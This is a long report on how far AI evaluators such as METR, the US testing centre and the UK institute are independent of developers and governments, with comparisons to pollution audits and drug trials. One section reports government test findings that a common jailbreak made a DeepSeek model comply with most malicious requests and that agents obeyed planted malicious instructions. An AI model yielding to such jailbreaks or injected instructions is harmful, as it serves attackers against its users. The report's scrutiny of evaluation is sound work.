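METR is funded differently from a commercial auditor. It says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, or donations made at their direction. The rule on employee donations may once have been looser. In an undated forum post, METR's founder Beth Barnes said that it was open to donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

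METR's listed donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European Union's AI Office. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR's funding from donors protects it from the pressure that an auditor with one large client would feel. If Anthropic stopped working with it, METR could still pay its staff. But donors can't buy it access to Anthropic's unreleased models. METR also accepts significant amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs for its tests and research. It could presumably pay for some of this itself, but only for models on public sale.

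Some evaluators consider it proper to take fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation. A disclosed fee makes the financial tie obvious, but METR's dependence on access is harder to quantify.

### Friends, former colleagues and shared beliefs

METR's critics mostly object to its social and intellectual ties. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. The Argentine news site El Destape describes some of these links. METR began as a team in the Alignment Research Center, which former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano led. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR's staff include former employees of both companies and Anthropic. Some of its main funders have ties to effective altruism.

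METR employs former staff of AI developers partly because few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned by working for a company that builds them. A rule that excluded all former employees would make METR more independent but probably less competent.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

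Anthropic has compared evaluators like METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't send its examiners home after an unwelcome report. Embedding evaluators, like embedding examiners, could also lead to what Kwak called cultural capture. Anthropic also requires METR's embedded team to keep its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer colleagues who could notice if the team's judgement began to drift.

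A more elaborate accusation spread on social media in September 2026. The writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately depends on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, and that the money reached METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim but said it hadn't evaluated whether it was true. Moskovitz replied that the Anthropic shares were all in a foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares hadn't gone to Coefficient Giving.

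Several conditions would have to hold for this money to affect METR's reports. The two organisations would have to give METR a substantial amount. METR's published list of donors, which is incomplete, names neither of them. The grantmakers would also have to care about the value of Anthropic's shares, and METR's staff would have to know this and change a finding because of it. Bass's account mainly concerns the first condition. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence for the others before calling METR captured.

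METR responds to the general charge by pointing to its funding rules and conflict-of-interest policy. It says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it tries to reduce its conflicts and discloses those that remain. The rules address the suggestion that Anthropic pays METR, but not the charge that METR's staff think like Anthropic's, because no funding rule could prevent that.

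Critics often accuse METR of being close to both Anthropic and effective altruism, but these ties could bias it in opposite directions. Friendship with Anthropic's staff would tend to make METR lenient towards Anthropic, while sharing the outlook of effective altruists would tend to make it too alarmed about risk. A reader who believes both charges therefore can't tell from them whether the true risk is higher or lower than METR reports.

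Both biases could operate at once, with METR exaggerating the danger of AI in general while going easier on Anthropic than on its rivals. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it could benefit from both. Someone could test this by checking whether METR judges Anthropic more gently than OpenAI or Google on the same evidence. The Frontier Risk Report covered all three, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so it withheld the kind of evidence that might have cleared it of favoring Anthropic.

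### The review that criticised Anthropic

The best evidence against the charge of leniency is a review METR published on 8 May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show where its limits lay. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR found several problems with the survey:

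- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero.
- Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent messages to these five to clarify what they meant, but not to those whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
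- Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.
- The survey's introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage low answers.

METR also thought the argument had a gap, because Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could also be dangerous if it sped up research enormously while humans still chose the overall direction.

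METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of customer use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review and plenty of time to object to it. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. Anthropic made no redactions and allowed publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) records that Anthropic also had a veto over METR's review of 20 October and made no redactions to it.

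The veto was also weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review appeared.

Anthropic planned to correct its report, including the statement about the survey's participants, so METR prepared an updated review without two of its original criticisms. Publishing only that version would have left no record of Anthropic's mistakes. As a further precaution, METR published both versions, explained the differences and advised readers to refer to the original.

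A published finding against a developer's interest shows that the evaluator was willing to write it and that the developer, if it had a veto, didn't use it. It is weaker evidence that a more damaging finding would also be published. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had argued badly for a correct conclusion, a criticism Anthropic could tolerate. A review concluding that the risk was high might have delayed a product or attracted regulators, and readers can't tell from the May review whether Anthropic would have let METR publish it.

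The size of the concession therefore affects how much the review should reassure a reader about METR. Suppose the reader initially thought there was a 30% chance that METR was captured, and that an independent evaluator would publish criticism like this 60% of the time and a captured one 20% of the time. The review then lowers the probability of capture to about 13%. If METR is right 90% of the time when independent and always reports "low risk" when captured, the likelihood ratio of a later "low risk" verdict rises from 2.5 to 4.3. But if captured evaluators publish mild criticism half the time, perhaps because developers find that it makes them look open, the probability of capture falls only to 26% and the ratio rises only to about 2.8.

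The May review is also some evidence against the opposite charge, that METR exaggerates risk. An evaluator determined to spread alarm could have stopped after showing that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but METR went on to say that the risk was very low. METR risked little by saying so, because the review didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and few people still feared Opus 4.6. A stronger test of METR's independence from both camps would be a verdict on Anthropic's most capable model, published under the October terms, which no longer let Anthropic veto it.

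## How governments can influence official AI evaluations

A government evaluator's political superiors can replace its director, choose what it evaluates and stop it from publishing. US officials appear to have used all three powers over the country's main testing centre. The UK's institute is larger and has published more findings, but it too depends on developers to hand over their models.

### The US testing centre in 2026

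The US centre has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the first renaming hardly affected the centre's main work, testing advanced models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

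Much of what is known about the centre's troubles in 2026 comes from unnamed sources. The main accounts are a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

| 2026 | On the public record | Known from unnamed sources |
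|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns left four days after becoming director | White House officials removed him, partly over his ties to Anthropic |
| May | The centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the announcement later vanished from its website | White House officials ordered the removal |
| June | A presidential order gave security agencies the lead in testing models' hacking abilities | Officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the order |
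| August | The White House had finished a framework for testing new models but did not publish it | — |
| November | The centre had no permanent director | Officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office |

Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, so officials could reasonably worry about him evaluating those companies' models. Critics make the same objection to METR's staff. But Burns had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, and the government presumably knew his career history when it appointed him. Hindustan Times reported that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, his successors had reason to fear that they could be fired for a favourable finding about Anthropic.

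His replacement, Chris Fall, lasted a few months. The Associated Press reported that Fall resigned, but a Democratic congressman's letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted him too. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

The missing announcement doesn't show that the company agreements ended. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing advanced models. The instruction to stop publishing matters more to outsiders, because unpublished tests give them no evidence. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, is the person most clearly linked to that instruction. According to Hindustan Times, he wanted security to play a larger part in testing.

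The halt was partial, since the centre released two assessments of Chinese models in July. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still showed one of them as its latest news in late November.

The November report about the White House relies on two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. An informal arrangement may leave no public record, so outsiders would struggle to learn whether anyone had used it to change a finding. But nobody has publicly identified a finding that the White House altered. The centre was also never independent of the president in the way METR is, because the Commerce Department already answered to him.

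### A secret testing framework

Under the June order, companies may volunteer to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News reported that the framework for these reviews was ready by the start of August but remained confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted a new model called Astra and that the process was "productive". The public therefore knew that a review had taken place, but not what the reviewers looked for or found.

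When an evaluation's standard and results are both secret, a pass is almost impossible to interpret because readers can't tell how strict the reviewers are. The likelihood ratio of a pass could be 1, if reviewers pass every model, or close to 10, if they fail nine out of ten dangerous models and pass nearly all the safe ones.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a joint letter in which prominent organisations on the left and right asked for the framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents. It did so in a letter, whereas the June instruction was not in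 writing.

Some of the secrecy is sensible. If the government published its test tasks, developers could train their models on them, and the tests would stop measuring anything useful. But the government could still disclose which dangers it tests for, who decides whether a model passes, and how many models have failed, much as examination boards publish a syllabus without publishing the questions.

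### The arguments for and against White House control

Officials have a good reason to keep some findings secret, because a report explaining how a model broke into a computer network could help an attacker repeat the break-in. Security agencies also know things about foreign attackers that a small civilian office doesn't. The June order required the heads of the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences and protect its technology from foreign adversaries.

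As with a developer's redactions, this argument justifies withholding attack methods better than withholding every result. The government also weakened the argument by disclosing, in one of the July reports, that a Chinese model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. A defender could answer that people would soon have found this out anyway because the Chinese developer was about to let anyone download the model, which would not be true of an unreleased American model.

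Supporters of closer White House control also think it could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it needs. Britain has a similar arrangement. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it cites her dual role as one of the reasons for the institute's influence. Close ties to a head of government can therefore help an evaluator, as long as the evaluator can still publish results that its superiors dislike.

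Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objected that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The institute's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, published in June, argues more broadly that gutted agencies and outside influence give people little reason to trust the administration's oversight.

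The most telling objection came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd, who wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI keep working and to allow publication of its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His concern is harder to dismiss as partisan because a senator has little to gain from questioning his own party's administration. But his request was modest, since it let officials decide what was possible, and they could have met much of it by publishing only reports on Chinese models.

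OpenAI also lobbied for the centre and called for it to have more money and responsibility. The company may think the centre is skilled, but it may also prefer a familiar civilian tester to security officials who might delay a release. OpenAI's support is therefore weak evidence that the centre is independent of the industry.

### The reports on Chinese models

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. NIST's list of CAISI publications up to June 2026 shows no comparable report on an American model in that period. Under Biden, the centre published two tests of models that were not yet on the market, both run jointly with the UK institute.

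The choice of subject was openly political. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Politics also seems to have affected the timing. According to Just Security, the centre tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results were held up for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't make up their minds.

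NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

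The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. This objection is compatible with the test results, which measured how easily others could misuse or trick the models. That ease is a real weakness, but it is not a sign that DeepSeek had hidden anything in them. Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general went well beyond the tests, which covered three models from one company.

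Not every result suited him. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, placed that model behind the leading American models overall but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. It also showed how much the language of a test can affect the result, as the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

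The next evaluation caused the most argument. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on 1 May, put that model about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only about two months. To combine scores from different tests, the centre used a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at:

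1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The centre then converted ability into points, so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three of the nine benchmarks account for most of the gap, and the scores support this.

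| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
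| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The average gap is about 35 points on the top three tests and 4 on the rest. The centre gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and hacking and abstract reasoning each had only one benchmark among these nine tests. On these tests alone, that weighting would give the top three about half of the total weight. DeepSeek V4's hacking score was also estimated from a sample of the tasks.

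None of this shows that the centre rigged the comparison. The centre says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Several of the tests with small gaps were too easy for both models to reveal much difference. The PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tasks were not public, so DeepSeek had less chance to prepare its model for them. A large gap on unfamiliar tasks may be the better guide to what the model can do.

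Brand and Lambert also complained that the centre ran models in a simple setup with a fixed budget, instead of the more elaborate software programmers use with them. This could understate every model's ability, though not necessarily by the same amount. Brand thinks open models are close to the leading ones, while Lambert thinks they are further behind.

Outside measurements suggest that "about eight months" is a reasonable estimate of the gap, but they give less support to the claim that the gap is growing. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of ability, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. McGuire, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, also judged that DeepSeek V4 could not compete with the best American models. The centre's chart showed China falling further behind,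 but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap.

### The reports that appeared after the halt

The two July reports are the best evidence of how the centre behaved under the new restrictions. The centre completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, about a month after the reported instruction to stop publishing. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives 17 July as the release date. Either the halt allowed exceptions or someone with authority lifted it for this report, but no public explanation establishes which.

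The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long and describes the methods in detail. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. It judged the model similar to an American one released six months earlier, and in hacking to one released four months earlier. These gaps are smaller than the eight months CAISI had reported for DeepSeek V4, which doesn't fit a simple story of China falling behind.

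The testers also took steps that helped GLM-5.2. They used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests; without it, the model's scores would have been 5–10% lower. They checked their setup by reproducing two of the company's published results, and they reported that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models they had tested. Testers determined to discredit a Chinese model would probably not have done these things.

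The unfavourable results concerned safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that testers gave it. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. The comparison needs care because the testers ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, but tested the American models with the developers' extra filters switched on. That is a fair test for someone who downloads GLM-5.2, though the report acknowledges that results might differ on Z.ai's own service.

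On 23 July, the centre and its UK counterpart published a joint report on Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot released the model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The report warns that the network had no active defenders and that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

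The two July reports give GLM-5.2 different scores on that benchmark, 21.4% and 24%, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between Kimi K3 and the American leaders is too large for such variation to explain. The centre's most hawkish superiors might have liked a more frightening result, while those most inclined to boast might have preferred that Kimi K3 not finish the attack at all.

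### Accurate tests can still give a misleading picture

Suppose the centre tests 20 American and 20 Chinese models, and half of each group fails an important security test. If it publishes reports on only the ten Chinese failures, every report could be accurate, but anyone who counted them would wrongly conclude that only Chinese models fail.

The real reports are better than this, because they compare Chinese models with American ones on the same tasks. The comparison can help a company choose between GLM-5.2 and an American model. It is much less useful for judging whether an American model is safe enough to use, because the centre chose the tests to assess the Chinese model and reports the American scores only for comparison. For example, the centre found American models better at refusing malicious requests, but that doesn't show that they refuse often enough.

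Just Security makes a reasonable case for concentrating on Chinese models: American developers already publish extensive safety documents and Chinese developers don't, so government tests fill a gap. But American developers write those documents themselves, so official tests of their models would be a useful check. The UK institute had the opposite imbalance, since its published evaluations covered only American systems before 2026.

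The centre has published some results that its superiors had reason to dislike. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. In May 2026 it compared a newer pair and found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the American model on five of seven benchmarks. This contradicted a message Lutnick had promoted, which is evidence that the testers were not simply writing what he wanted.

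Political pressure can also make reports on China less harsh. Khanna complained in August that the centre was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. The first two reports covered Chinese propaganda, but the assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on it. The centre may have dropped the subject to save time, or officials may have had diplomatic reasons to avoid it. A reader who assumes the government always wants bad news about China could therefore misjudge which findings go against its interest.

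Besides testing, the centre's official tasks from NIST include guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Staff who must promote an industry abroad may find it awkward to publish its failures. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat tests on open-weight models, so readers can check those reports against other researchers' results. They can't check reports on closed American models this way, and the missing reports would have been most valuable for those models.

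### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Governments also make judgements about AI companies that sound like safety findings but don't come from tests. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

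The Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. They reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery,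 but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the California judge's order permanently blocks one designation while the other stays in force. Anthropic has challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

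The label therefore gives a hospital manager almost no evidence about whether Claude gives dangerous advice or leaks patients' records. The manager could still learn from the dispute that customers of any closed model, including those made by Anthropic's competitors, depend on a supplier that can change or restrict it.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The June export controls are harder to interpret because tests may have played some part in the decision. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to citizens, and that Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5. A rule based on citizenship makes more sense if the government feared foreign hackers than if it feared the models would escape human control.

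The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, it resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. These tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer had some reason to stress the neglect of expert advice, because its article argues for a stronger centre and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on AI safety.

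If officials would have imposed the controls whatever the tests showed, the controls are no evidence about how dangerous the models were. The feud with Anthropic makes this more plausible, but doesn't prove it. The models did have real hacking abilities, and Anthropic's own safety documents list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found in the models. Those findings are a better basis for estimating the danger than the controls, which are mainly evidence of what the administration wanted.

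### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute has far more money than the US centre and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press put the US centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and the UK institute's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

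The UK institute's findings are also more visible than CAISI's. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This may partly reflect what each institute lets developers disclose, so it doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing. The UK institute also evaluated an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, in April. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* cites that evaluation as support for Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking skill, which sceptics might otherwise have dismissed as publicity.

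British ministers can influence their institute as well. In February 2025, the government shifted the institute's focus away from AI safety in the broad sense and, at the same time, signed a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). A government that relies on a company's products may not welcome bad news about them. There is no public evidence that the deal changed a test result, and the vulnerabilities listed in Anthropic's documents suggest that the institute kept looking for problems.

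The institute's dependence on developers became obvious on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* summarises a Financial Times report that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. American organisations did get access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that British officials saw the decision as Anthropic falling into line with the Trump administration.

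Anthropic gave no public explanation, so this remains a suspicion. The company may have had a practical reason, such as a tight schedule or a limited release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* quotes the Cabinet Office as saying the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. Neither side said whether the institute would receive the model later.

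Because the omission became public, readers know that Mythos 5.1 was released without a check that earlier models had received. They also know that the lack of a British pre-release report doesn't mean the institute found something alarming. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it could not have insisted on testing the model even with a larger budget.

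## Who chooses, pays and checks the evaluator

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it, so the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Measuring how much this distorts reports is hard because someone has to repeat the auditor's work. Researchers have repeated audits of factory pollution in India, and have made rougher comparisons for drug trials and credit ratings.

### The Gujarat experiment

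Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, take pollution readings and report to the plant and the state regulator.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. This happened under rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports.

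Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of these for the new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

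- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

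Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found that 59% of readings exceeded the limit and only 19% fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

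The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants under the new one. Better incentives therefore improved the work of auditors whose qualifications hadn't changed.

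These figures show roughly how strong a clean report was as evidence of compliance. Under the old system, about 44% of readings actually exceeded the limit, and auditors passed roughly 65% of those. If they also passed every reading that was truly within the limit, a pass had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favor of compliance. Under the new system, they passed about 14% of the excessive readings, which raises the ratio to about 7.

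Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of this difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since it ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

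The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and some may only work together. For example, without repeat readings, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept making up numbers, and a reputation for leniency would still have attracted customers if auditors hadn't been assigned at random.

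The bonus started a year after the other changes, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Auditors in the new system reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more pollution as soon as the bonus began, though something else could have changed at the same time. The checks may also have worked on their own. Auditors who had just had a surprise check at one plant under the old system became more accurate at other plants under that system. Two years was too short to learn whether auditors and colleges would eventually collude.

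### Drug trials and credit ratings

Medicine has much more data than the Gujarat experiment, but nobody assigns sponsors to drug trials at random. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined evidence from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference, and the last column gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

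| Feature of the study | Papers | Frequency in industry studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |

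The reviewers found no clear bias in results on harms, but with only four papers they could have missed a large one. They also found no difference in how well studies randomised patients, followed them up or reported all the outcomes they had measured. Industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only these standard signs of quality would have missed the bias, which may lie in choices such as which drug to compare against or what dose to use. AI evaluators also make many choices that a checklist of good methods might not cover.

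The average bias in medicine is much smaller than the cancer-drug figures Goldman cited suggest. If half of independent studies were favourable, a ratio of 1.27 between the industry and independent rates would make about 64% of industry studies favourable. The share would be the same if 27% of industry studies were certain to favour the sponsor and the rest were as impartial as independent ones. In the single-evaluator model, a favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 when c is 0.27.

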